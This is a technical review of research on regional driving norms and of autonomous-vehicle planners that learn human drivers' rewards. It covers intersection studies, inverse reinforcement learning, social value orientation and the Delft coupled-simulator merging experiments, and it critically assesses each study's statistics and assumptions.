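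They fitted these rules with *Gaussian process regression*, which predicts the output in a new situation from the outputs in recorded ones. A function called the kernel determines how much each recorded situation counts, and therefore what shapes the fitted rule can take. Theirs is

$$
k(x,y) = x \cdot y + \beta\, e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\ell^2}.
$$

The first term produces a straight-line rule, like the response maps. The second lets the response curve, for example so that a driver reacts strongly to a nearby car and hardly at all to a distant one. The length ℓ sets how different two situations can be before the action in one no longer helps predict the action in the other. The fitting procedure picks the β and ℓ that make the recorded actions most probable. The model is ordinary linear regression when β = 0, and the second term dominates as β grows.

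DiPirro and colleagues treat a β below 1 as a sign that the linear part captures more of the structure, though they acknowledge that this threshold is rough. Under this kernel, the linear part's expected contribution grows with the size of the inputs, so near zero the nonlinear part can dominate even when β is small. For acceleration on the approach, β was between 0.07 and 0.09 in all four combinations of city and leading car. Inside the junction, when the car from one particular side arrived first, β rose to 1.1 for Israeli drivers and 3.1 for New Yorkers. It reached 9.0 for the same New York group as they left the junction. They attribute this to "stuttering", in which drivers hesitated, moved and hesitated again. The linear model therefore seems to fail where an AV would most need to predict the other driver.

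The combined kernel also fitted worse than either part alone, with an average squared error of 0.110, compared with 0.027 for the linear kernel and 0.002 for the flexible one. DiPirro and colleagues still prefer the combination because the linear kernel misses known hesitation and the flexible one tends to overfit. But they set aside a fifth of the data for checking, and if these errors come from that fifth, overfitting should already have raised the flexible kernel's error.

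A gain of +0.4 between the lengthways gap and acceleration means that, with inputs scaled from −1 to 1, widening the gap by 0.5 raises the predicted acceleration by 0.2. The driver speeds up while the other car is far away and eases off as it gets close. With a gain of −0.4, the driver does the opposite.

On the approach, this gain was typically positive in New York and negative in Israel. A shuffling test on the difference between the city averages gave a p-value of 0.02. DiPirro and colleagues suggest that New Yorkers speed up to use the empty space ahead, while Israelis hesitate. Inside the junction, the gains for correcting a wide or tight turn varied more among Israeli drivers, with p-values near zero. Many of them also corrected more strongly.

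These results come from very few encounters. The researchers dropped 21 in which somebody failed to turn left and state that 42 remained, but their breakdown adds up to 52, with 27 from Israel and 25 from New York. They also compared eight gains in each of three zones, which makes 24 comparisons. If the gains were independent and the cities identical, at least one comparison would have a p-value of 0.02 or lower more than a third of the time, and the researchers mention no correction for multiple comparisons.

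Even a real difference in the approach gain might not reflect a difference in how drivers respond to each other. The gap between two cars shrinks as they approach a junction, so a driver who accelerates early and brakes late will have a positive gain even if they would have driven the same way alone. The 57 recordings that the 2024 study discarded because the drivers did not interact could provide a comparison, though there would be few for any single layout.

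The researchers did not ask drivers in either study whether a manoeuvre seemed normal to them, and they concede that something other than local norms could explain the differences. This evidence does not yet justify programming an AV to hesitate in Haifa.

### Different drivers or different roads

Recordings from real roads offer far more data, but the roads differ as well as the drivers. In *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics*, Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) compared ten public datasets from several countries. They calibrated the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that also controlled the intersection car, on US data, and it did markedly worse elsewhere. Much of the data overlapped between countries, but Chinese drivers consistently left the shortest distances to the car ahead. Their time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) still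 stayed high, at around 16 seconds.

Taourarti and colleagues suggest that this combination may reflect a cultural approach to risk, but slow, dense traffic would also produce it. A driver 8 metres behind another car and closing at half a metre per second has a time to collision of 16 seconds, as in most traffic jams. The drop in the American model's performance can't be attributed to national habits alone, because the datasets mix motorways with city streets and cover different road designs.

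Using recordings from a single project removes some of these differences. In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) used nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They searched for the Intelligent Driver Model settings that best reproduced the traffic in each city.

| City | Minimum gap (m) | Time gap (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum braking (m/s²) |
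|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that Boston drivers tailgate more than Pittsburgh drivers. The fitted minimum gap is consistent with this, at 1 metre in Boston and 2 metres in Pittsburgh, but it matters mainly when cars are almost stationary. At a steady 5 metres per second, the desired gap is 1 + 1.5 × 5 = 8.5 metres in Boston and 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 metres in Pittsburgh, so the fitted Boston drivers follow less closely. Several combinations of settings may fit the traffic about equally well, in which case no single combination describes a local habit.

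Their other evidence is the distance between the recording car and the vehicle in front, but that distance partly reflects how the project's own test drivers behaved. The streets also differ. Vasudevan and colleagues mention Las Vegas junctions with eight lanes in each direction and double-parked cars in Boston.

### What a model has to relearn in a new place

Developers can measure the difference more practically by moving a trained model to another city and seeing which parts need changing. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted a motorway model to other countries by changing only twelve weights. The model has a large network that represents each possible action with twelve features, which the weights combine into a score. The team trained the network on the German highD recordings, kept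 it fixed, and relearned the weights from 1.33 per cent of a Chinese dataset or 2.2 per cent of the American NGSIM data.

They then checked how well the model reproduced drivers' times to collision. Without new weights, the German model's error was 5.5 seconds in China and 5.3 in the United States. Relearning the weights reduced the errors to 1.8 and 0.4 seconds. A different type of network, trained from scratch on 80 per cent of the local data, had errors of 2.4 and 3.4 seconds.

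Lu and colleagues call the twelve weights the "driving culture", but the weights may reflect congestion more than culture. The German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second and the others at 0 to 25, and the Chinese dataset was made for studying traffic jams. Comparing a clear German motorway with a jammed one would show whether the weights also have to change with congestion. Even without new weights, the German model matched the average speeds of slow, medium and fast Chinese drivers to within 0.3 metres per second, probably because its inputs already include the car's current speed.

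City streets require more relearning. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by behaviour cloning on Boston traffic from nuPlan and tested it in simulated Singapore. It reached its destination in 42 per cent of attempts, left the road in 36 per cent and collided with another vehicle in only 3.9 per cent. These results suggest that road layout and driving on the left were bigger problems than local driving norms.

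They adapted the policy through self-play, in which copies of it drive among one another and learn from rewards and penalties. On Singapore's map, the copies received rewards for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and departing from the habits learned in Boston. Success rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on the version, without any recordings of Singaporean drivers. Behaviour cloning on 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios reached 55 per cent.

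Self-play updated the whole policy over a billion simulated steps, a far larger change than Lu and colleagues' twelve numbers. The results suggest that a city's map accounts for much of what a policy must relearn. They are weaker evidence about norms, because the same policy drove every moving vehicle in the main tests. If all the cars shared a Boston habit that would startle a Singaporean driver, it could go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues also warn that maps do not capture driving culture well.

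Adapting a model during use recovers less of the loss. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes tests in three Singapore districts of SparseDrive, a network trained only on Boston data. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. Adaptation recovered 10 to 36 per cent of the difference. Before adaptation, the collision rate was 0.51 per cent in Holland Village and 0.10 per cent in Queenstown. Drivers in two districts of one city probably share most of their norms, so a gap this wide is another reason to suspect differences in the roads.

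### Pooled, local or adaptive models

A developer could train one model on recordings from everywhere, train a separate model for each place, or build one that infers local norms from the traffic around the vehicle.

Wayve, a British company, favours a single pooled model. According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, a model first developed in the UK performed almost as well on American roads as on British ones after 500 hours of additional US data, gathered over eight weeks. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the company drove one model in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days with no retraining. This is good evidence that a pooled model can cope with unfamiliar roads, but driving as local people expect is harder. Wang and colleagues add that Wayve's approach still needs new demonstrations where traffic patterns are very different. A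 pooled model may also average the driving norms of different places unless it can infer from its inputs which place it is in.

Lu and colleagues' results support using local models, since recalibration required very little data and sharply reduced the errors. But grouping drivers by city is crude. When Vasudevan and colleagues fitted driver settings to each recording separately, 16 clusters of behaviour worked best for planning, four times the number of cities, and many of the behaviours appeared in more than one city.

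They used those clusters to build a planner that infers how people are driving. A network takes the map and the last two seconds of nearby traffic as input and picks the cluster that fits. The planner then uses that cluster's settings to simulate how other cars would react to each of its possible paths. On a set of difficult scenarios, it scored 78.9 out of 100, against 78.0 for a version with city-specific settings and 75.2 for an earlier planner that assumed other cars would keep a constant speed. Leaving a city out of the training data lowered the planner's score in that city by at most 0.4 points.

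This makes inference look promising, particularly for cities with no local recordings. The test was easy, though, because the simulated cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model with the same fixed settings in every city. Most of the gain over the earlier planner could come from assuming that other cars react at all, and switching from city settings to inferred ones added less than a point. Two seconds of traffic may also be too little to show who normally goes first, especially at a quiet junction where the only other car is the one the AV has to negotiate with.

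For now, the most sensible starting point seems to be a pooled model that takes local context as an input, corrected with local recordings where it misjudges people. There is no evidence yet on how local drivers react to a model trained elsewhere. Researchers could train one intersection car on the New York pairs and another on the Haifa pairs, then have drivers in both cities encounter both cars. If each group found its own city's car more familiar and less stressful, local training would be worthwhile.

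## A car that learns drivers' rewards and plans for their responses

A car that drives as local people do can still get stuck if it plans as though nobody will make room for it. Suppose a five-metre car has to join a slow queue in which drivers leave four-metre gaps. If its planner predicts that every driver will keep the same gap, it will find no safe path into the queue, and the car will wait until the queue has gone. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*. Their robots had to cross dense crowds, where a planner can find every path unsafe and stop the robot.

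Trautman and Krause found that freezing had little to do with the individual forecasts or the uncertainty about them, so improving those forecasts is unlikely to prevent it. In the queue, even a perfect forecast of what drivers will do if left alone contains only four-metre gaps, because it omits the possibility that someone will drop back once the car starts to move over. Trautman, Ma and colleagues later argued in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating this kind of cooperation.

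To anticipate cooperation, a planner needs a model of how a driver will respond to something the car has not yet done. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built one by inferring from recorded driving what a driver was trying to achieve, then calculating how a driver with those goals would respond to each of the car's possible plans.

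### Inferring a reward from recorded driving

The first stage is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring from recorded behaviour the reward that would make the behaviour a good choice. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation that sets out the method in detail, writes the driver's reward at each moment as a weighted sum:

$$
r_H = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_n\phi_n
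$$

Each φ is a *feature*, a number that describes one thing a driver might care about. Sadigh chose five by hand: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. The method learns the weights *w*, which set how much each feature counts.

People don't drive perfectly, so the method assumes only that better actions are more likely. If *R*ₕ is the driver's total reward over a short stretch of driving, the probability of a sequence of actions *u*ₕ is

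$$
P(u_H \mid w) = \frac{e^{R_H(u_H)}}{\int e^{R_H(u)}\,du},
$$

where the integral covers everything else the driver could have done. This is the *maximum-entropy* model. Fitting it means finding the weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

Suppose an AV moves into the lane just ahead of a driver, who can brake or continue. Braking loses 2 metres per second of speed and gives a closeness of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a collision. Continuing loses no speed but gives a closeness of 0.8. With a weight of −1 for each metre per second lost and −5 for closeness, the reward is −2 − 1 = −3 for braking and −4 for continuing. The probability of braking is then *e*⁻³/(*e*⁻³ + *e*⁻⁴), or 0.73. If the closeness weight were −3, the rewards would be −2.6 and −2.4, and the probability would be 0.45. A recording in which the driver braked is therefore evidence for −5 over −3. But braking would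 be even more probable with a weight of −10, so the method also needs recordings in which drivers accepted some closeness.

Sadigh's recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among computer-driven cars on fixed routes, so they contain no mutual adjustment.

### Choosing a plan by the response to it

In the second stage, the AV has to choose its own actions. Game theory offers a general way to treat two drivers who each plan around the other, but Sadigh gives two reasons for not using it in full. The computation is too heavy, and people don't work out the equilibrium of a game in everyday tasks. Sadigh assumes instead that the human simply picks the best response to what the AV is about to do. The AV then picks the plan whose best response suits it most:

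$$
u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H), \qquad
u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)
$$

Here *u*ᵣ is the AV's plan and *R*ᵣ is its reward, which the engineer writes. One optimisation is nested inside the other, because scoring each AV plan requires first finding the human's best response to it.

In the example, suppose the AV receives a reward of 3 for reaching the new lane and loses 5 times the closeness between the cars. If it stays in its lane, both cars continue and the closeness is zero.

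| AV's action | Driver's action | Driver's reward | AV's reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Moves over | Brakes | −3 | 2 |
| Moves over | Keeps going | −4 | −1 |
| Stays | Brakes | −2 | 0 |
| Stays | Keeps going | 0 | 0 |

If the AV moves over, the driver's best response is to brake, which gives the AV 2. Staying gives it 0, so the AV moves over. A planner that expected the driver to keep going whatever the AV did would compare −1 with 0 and stay, which is a small example of the freezing robot problem.

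Real plans are sequences of steering and acceleration, so the planner can't list them all. It starts with one plan and improves it in small steps, for which it needs to know how a slight change in the AV's plan would change the human's response. At a best response, the slope of the human's reward is zero, and it must still be zero after the AV's plan changes slightly. For a single human action *h* and a single AV action *a*, this gives

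$$
\frac{dh^*}{da} = -\frac{\partial^2 R_H/\partial h\,\partial a}{\partial^2 R_H/\partial h^2}.
$$

For instance, let *a* be how far the AV moves over and *h* how hard the human brakes, and suppose the human's reward is −*h*² − (*h* − *a*)². The first term penalizes braking, and the second penalizes braking too little or too much for the intrusion. The formula gives −2/(−4) = 1/2, so each extra unit of intrusion produces half a unit of braking. The AV carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what the human did, and plans again.

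The scheme assumes that the human knows the AV's plan. Sadigh defends this by arguing that the plan covers such a short time that a driver can guess it from the AV's current movement. The scheme also assumes that the human never tries to influence the AV, although drivers do this when they speed up to close a gap.

### What the car made drivers do

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals while watching the road from above on a screen. The baseline version of the AV had a reward much like the one learned from the human driver. The other version had an extra term meant to produce a particular effect on the person. To make people slow down, for example, the term was minus the square of the person's speed.

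With this term, the AV pulled in front of people, and they drove significantly slower than in the comparison trials. It straddled two lanes of a three-lane road to make people change lanes, and they moved towards the free lane, on the left or the right as intended. At a junction, it backed up slightly, and significantly more people crossed first. All three effects had p-values below 0.0001. On average, people moved in the direction the model predicted, though they didn't follow it exactly.

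The AV pulled in, straddled lanes and reversed without being programmed to. Its planner found these manoeuvres by searching for whatever would change the human's best response, which is impressive for a model with five features and one driver's data. But the effects are unsurprising, since almost anyone would avoid a car that blocked two lanes. An engineer could also have written that manoeuvre by hand. The study didn't test hand-written manoeuvres or deliberately wrong weights, so it can't show how much the learned reward contributed. The small p-values come from many trials by only ten participants.

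One set of weights can't describe every driver, so Sadigh also had the AV estimate what kind of driver it was facing. Suppose that a distracted driver has the closeness weight of −3 from the example and an attentive one has −5, and that the AV initially considers them equally likely. If the AV moves over and the driver brakes, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.45), or 0.62. If the AV stays in its lane, closeness is zero whatever the driver does, so both kinds behave alike and the estimate remains at 0.5. Because the AV learns about the driver only if it provokes a response, Sadigh added a reward for reducing uncertainty about the driver. The AV then began to nudge towards the next lane, brake lightly in front of people and inch into junctions.

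In a test with eight people, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone, this probing identified their state more accurately than passive observation did. But Sadigh reports that during the experiments the AV sometimes came too close to the human's car and even collided with it, because the AV's ordinary reward did not balance safety and progress well enough. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined the two lines of work and extended the probing to drivers' intentions, such as whether someone wants to merge.

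### Adding concern for the other driver

In these models, people brake for a merging car only because they don't want to hit it. Real drivers also make room when they could safely refuse. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represented this with *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and others. They express it as an angle φ (not the features above), which combines a driver's own reward *r*₁ with the other driver's reward *r*₂:

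$$
g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2
$$

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, counts both drivers' rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other's loss. Suppose letting someone merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. An egoistic driver refuses, while a prosocial driver scores it at 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 3 = 1.4 and makes room. The two terms cancel at about 18°, so drivers with angles between that and 90° make room.

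Schwarting and colleagues also dropped the assumption that one driver leads and the other only reacts, because in much traffic it isn't clear who would lead. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. To estimate a driver's angle, they predict the paths that different angles would produce and see which is closest to the driver's path so far. They used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the underlying rewards from the NGSIM motorway recordings.

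They tested the forecasts on 92 merges from a congested Californian motorway in the same collection. The baseline planned for each driver separately and treated the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The game with egoistic drivers had an average squared position error of 0.947 times the baseline's. Giving each driver the best fixed angle for that encounter reduced this to 0.821 times, and updating the angle throughout the encounter reduced it to 0.753 times.

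This is the 25 per cent gain that Schwarting and colleagues report. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance fell by only about 13 per cent. Most of the gain came from the angles, and only about 5 percentage points came from treating the merge as a game. In one merge, the estimated angle for the driver behind started as egoistic, became more prosocial as the driver dropped back to open a gap, and returned to egoistic once the other car was in. A person's values are unlikely to change twice in a few seconds, so the angle may mostly track whether the driver is making room at the moment. That is useful for forecasting but doesn't reveal the driver's personality.

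The same caution applies to their finding that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. A driver whose lane is ending has to push in, whatever their personality, and a reward that doesn't fully account for that urgency would make them look competitive. Schwarting and colleagues tested the full system only with simulated drivers. In that system, an AV uses the estimated angles to plan its own merges and left turns.

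### The driver model on German motorways

None of this work had checked whether a driver with the learned reward would drive like a person from one moment to the next. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, replicated the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues and ran that check on the highD drone recordings of German motorways. They proceeded as follows:

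1. Extract all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 recordings. They left out changes to the right, which German drivers often make because the law requires it, since the reward has no feature for that rule.
2. Fit a separate set of weights to each lane change, as if each came from a different driver.
3. Put the model in the human's starting position, with the same surrounding traffic, and let it drive for as long as the recording lasts.
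4. Classify the result as a collision, leaving the road, a lane change or following the car ahead.
5. For lane changes and car-following, compare the safety margins with those of people.

The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, probably because of the speed feature, which measures how far a driver is from their desired speed. Siebinga and colleagues used each vehicle's highest recorded speed as the desired speed, and in nearly all the failures the procedure seemed to be moving toward weights that rewarded drivers for deviating from it.

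Of the 3,279 models that remained, 40.2 per cent changed lane as the human had, 26.7 per cent collided, 15.0 per cent left the road and 18.1 per cent stayed behind the car in front. If the failed fits are included in the total, the method reproduced only 24 per cent of the lane changes. Even the models that changed lane successfully were less cautious than people. Their average closing rate as they crossed the line corresponded to a collision in about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 for humans.

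These results are poor for a model tested on the same situations it had learned from. The model was also given the true future paths of all the surrounding vehicles, so the failures can't come from mispredicting them. Siebinga and colleagues attribute the failures to the features and the way fitting interacts with them. Suppose a driver pulls out to pass a lorry and enters the left lane fairly close to another car. Because the collision feature depends only on distance, fitting can reproduce this behaviour only by giving closeness a low weight. Moving into the left lane wouldn't increase the resulting model's reward, so it stays in its lane, and with so little weight on closeness it runs into the lorry.

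Assuming that the human drives optimally makes this worse. The fitting step allows for imperfect driving, but the model then maximises the flawed reward as well as it can.

A second problem is that the model planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, or about 6 metres at the average speed in the data. People change lanes to avoid getting stuck later, and such a short plan can't account for that benefit. Siebinga and colleagues kept the original model's five planning steps but matched the length of each step to the recordings, which were sampled 25 times a second. Some of the failures may therefore come from this choice rather than from the original design. The researchers left longer plans for later work.

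The test was also more demanding than the model's normal use in an AV, where it only has to forecast the next moment before the planner observes the real driver again. In the test, the model drove for whole recordings, so its errors could build up. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that a controller might remain safe despite a poor driver model, but they did not test a controller in this study. They also did not test the assumption that humans only react, because the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths.

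### Making the modelled driver more realistic

One reply is to plan for a *noisily rational* driver, who usually but not always takes the best action. Fitting the driver's reward already assumes this, but Sadigh's planner considers only the driver's best response. In the earlier example, the driver brakes with probability 0.73. Suppose the AV's reward if the driver keeps going is −10 rather than −1, because a crash is likely. A best-response planner ignores this outcome and still moves over. A planner that averages over both responses expects 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 10, or about −1.2, and stays in its lane. Sadigh calls a probabilistic driver model an important next step. The probing AV is partly probabilistic, since it averages over kinds of driver but still assumes that each kind gives its best response.

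Adding noise can't fix a badly chosen feature, however. A feature based on distance gives the same penalty to two cars 15 metres ahead, even if one is travelling at the driver's own speed and the other is 7.5 metres per second slower. The driver would never hit the first but would hit the second in two seconds. Noise would make the modelled driver's response less certain without making it depend on the closing speed. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing distance with time to collision, which seems more promising because it changes what the modelled driver responds to.

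Using a Nash equilibrium addresses a different weakness, the assumption that the human only reacts. It lets both drivers adjust, but it assumes that they reach a consistent pair of plans, so Sadigh's objection that people don't solve games on the road applies again. Experiments with pairs of merging drivers can test this assumption more directly than forecasts of recorded paths can. Recordings also leave it uncertain whether one driver was responding to the other, which makes a reward fitted to them uncertain too.

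### Influencing a driver and driving normally

Even a perfect driver model would not make the AV drive like a person, because the recordings shape the planner's predictions of other drivers, while an engineer writes the AV's own reward. In the worked example, the AV gains 2 by moving over and the driver loses 3 by having to brake. The move lowers their combined reward by 1, but the AV's reward leaves out the driver's loss. A planner with such a reward can use an accurate model of when people brake to find opportunities to cut in.

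Schwarting and colleagues' formula can restrain the AV by making it count the driver's reward as well as its own. The AV then moves over only when 2 cos φ is greater than 3 sin φ, which means at angles below about 34°. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested a similar approach with 21 people who had to swap lanes with an AV on a simulated road. They tried six levels of selfishness, and both cars merged sooner when the AV balanced the two rewards.

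Influencing other drivers can be a normal part of driving. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of Sadigh's approach, points out that people changing lanes nudge towards the next one, which leads the drivers there to slow down. But a nudge by someone who needs the lane, and who backs off if nobody makes room, differs from pulling in front of a person to slow them down. Both manoeuvres take account of the other driver's response, and the second may well succeed more often. The never-yield car in Yang and colleagues' experiment nearly always got drivers to wait, but they also found it the most stressful.

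Sadigh's user studies measured whether people moved as intended or whether the AV identified their state, not whether its driving seemed normal. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) came closer to testing whether it did in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. They adapted Sadigh and colleagues' controller for motorway merging in a virtual-reality simulator and recruited 20 people in pairs. Participants believed their partner was always driving the other car, but in half of their 40 trials it was the AV.

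Judged by outcomes alone, the AV did fairly well. Collisions occurred in 3 per cent of trials with the AV and 1 per cent of trials between people. The difference was not statistically significant, but 14 collisions in total are too few to rule out a real difference. People joining the motorway merged ahead of the AV somewhat less often than ahead of a human driver. They also looked at the AV for longer, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental effort, and reported feeling safe less often by the end of the merge.

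Each car had its own colour, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently. One wrote that the green car, an AV, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Another called the human-driven yellow car normal and the AVs aggressive and reckless. The colours and the questions about them may have encouraged people to look for differences. The simulator also had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads. The researchers had retuned the reward weights for the new setting, and different weights might have made the car drive more smoothly. Still, many people found this controller harder to read than a human driver, even though it plans explicitly around human responses.

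The 13 who noticed a difference also changed how they drove. Five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead of the AV, and seven became more cautious. A planner with one fixed set of weights for everybody would predict the same response from both groups, so it would be wrong about at least one.

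## Highway merging between two drivers

Sadigh's planner assumes that human drivers only react to an AV. Testing this assumption requires two people who can respond to each other and a researcher who decides how each encounter starts. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) ran such an experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, in which pairs of drivers repeatedly approached the same merge point.

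### Two drivers and one merge point

Nine pairs of people took part, with an average age of 25. Each person watched a screen that showed two merging lanes from above. They controlled their car's speed with pedals, and the car followed its lane by itself. The two drivers couldn't see each other and wore noise-cancelling headphones, so they could communicate only through their cars' movements.

Each trial covered 150 metres. For the first 50, the cars drove through a tunnel at constant speed, and the drivers could watch both cars but not control them. Once both cars had left the tunnel, the drivers gained control at the same moment and had about five seconds to decide who would go first. Siebinga and colleagues told the drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and that neither car had the right of way. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed.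 A collision paused the simulation for 20 seconds, which was longer than a trial.

The researchers controlled the cars' initial speeds and the *projected headway*, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither driver did anything. Either both cars started at 10 metres per second, or one started at 10.4 and the other at 9.6. The projected headway was 0, 2 or 4 metres in favour of either driver. The cars were 4.5 metres long, so they would always collide unless a driver acted. Each pair drove eleven combinations ten times. Of the 990 trials across all pairs, 28 ended in a collision.

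### Who went first

The table leaves out the collisions and combines mirror-image conditions, so that each row describes the encounter from one driver's side.

| Driver's projected lead | Driver's initial speed | How often this driver went first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 4 m | Same as the other's | Always | 99% |
| 4 m | 0.8 m/s slower | Always | Over 99% |
| 2 m | 0.8 m/s slower | In all trials but one | 99% |
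| 4 m | 0.8 m/s faster | In a large majority | 87% |
| None | 0.8 m/s slower | In a large majority | 94% |
| None | Same as the other's | About half the time | 50% |

The probabilities come from a formula that Siebinga and colleagues fitted to all the trials:

$$
\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 1.15\,h - 3.41\,\Delta v
$$

Here *P* is the probability that a driver goes first, *h* is that driver's projected lead in metres, and Δ*v* is how much faster that driver starts than the other, in metres per second. The full formula also has a small bias towards the right-hand driver, which was not statistically significant.

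The negative speed coefficient means that the faster driver tends to go second. If two cars would reach the merge point together, the faster one must start farther back, and in this experiment it was nearly 4 metres behind when the drivers gained control. The coefficient would be about −5.5 if people had looked only at who was ahead at that moment, and zero if they had looked only at who would be ahead at the merge point. The fitted value lies between the two, so people seem to use both the cars' current positions and where they are heading.

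Drivers resolved most conflicts quickly. Siebinga and colleagues measured the time from when the drivers gained control until the cars would no longer collide at their current speeds. According to their fitted model, this took about 1.6 seconds when neither driver had an advantage, but 0.6 seconds when the driver who went first had a 4-metre lead at equal speed. An AV that spends its first second deciding what to do could therefore miss much of the negotiation.

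The results also give reason not to infer drivers' personalities from recorded merges. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* labelled motorway drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed down for it. In most of the Delft conditions, the same driver went first in every pair, so the starting positions and speeds could explain many such labels. The same problem affects Schwarting and colleagues' estimates of how prosocial a driver is. However, the Delft drivers had been told to keep their speed and gained nothing by going first, so personality may matter more when a driver has a reason to hurry, such as being late for work.

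### Changing speed in steps

In many of the Delft trials, drivers held a pedal at one position for a while and then moved it to another, so a graph of their speed over time looks like a series of triangles. Siebinga and colleagues call this behavior *intermittent piecewise-constant control* and see it as evidence that people look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it no longer works.

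Long stretches of constant acceleration are a problem for models in which drivers continually adjust their acceleration to get the highest reward. Those models normally produce smooth curves, and adding random noise to the choices wouldn't create such stretches. But the experiment doesn't rule out every kind of optimisation, because a driver who found it tiresome to keep moving the pedal could act in steps. The vibrating wheel may also have encouraged steps, since it shook only when deviations were no longer small. Siebinga and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen truck drivers hold their inputs constant between decisions, which makes it less likely that the simulator alone produced this behaviour.

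Many drivers accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control. In most trials without a collision, one driver's first action was to speed up and the other's was to slow down, so they already had compatible ideas about who should go first. Since each pair met 110 times, some of this agreement could be a habit the pair had developed. Habit is unlikely to explain all of it, because different pairs settled on the same order in many conditions.

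### Modelling both drivers together

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, tried to reproduce these encounters with two simulated drivers. They built on a framework from *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), which treats a car's movements as messages about its driver's intentions. An earlier version of the paper, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), gives the full method. Each simulated driver works as follows:

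1. **Plan.** The driver picks one constant acceleration for the next six seconds. The best choice keeps the car close to its desired speed without accelerating or braking hard. The other car does not enter into this calculation except as a limit on how much risk the plan may carry.
2. **Observe.** The driver sees the other car's position and acceleration exactly but its speed only roughly.
3. **Form a belief.** The driver averages the other car's acceleration over the last four seconds and uses it to predict a range of future positions. The range is wider if the other driver has been inconsistent.
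4. **Estimate the risk.** The driver works out how likely it is that the two cars will overlap if the plan goes ahead.
5. **Replan if necessary.** If the risk rises above an upper threshold, the driver looks for an acceleration that brings it well below a lower one. Once the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to normal speed.

The belief about the other car's position *t* seconds from now is centred on the expected position and has a variance that grows with time:

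$$
\text{expected position} = p_0 + v_0t + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{a}t^2,
\qquad
\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\left[\left(\tfrac{a_c}{3}\right)^2 + \operatorname{var}(a)\right]
$$

The other car's current position is *p*₀ and its perceived speed is *v*₀. The average and variance of its recent accelerations are *ā* and var(*a*). The largest comfortable acceleration, *a*_c, is 1 metre per second squared. A second bell curve, with the same centre and three times the variance, allows for surprises such as emergency braking. The two curves have equal weight in the belief.

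Suppose both cars are about four seconds from the merge point and the other car has kept a steady 10 metres per second. The driver expects it to be 40 metres farther along in four seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.94 metres for the narrower curve. If the other car had kept alternating between speeding up and slowing down at half a metre per second squared, that standard deviation would be 1.7 metres.

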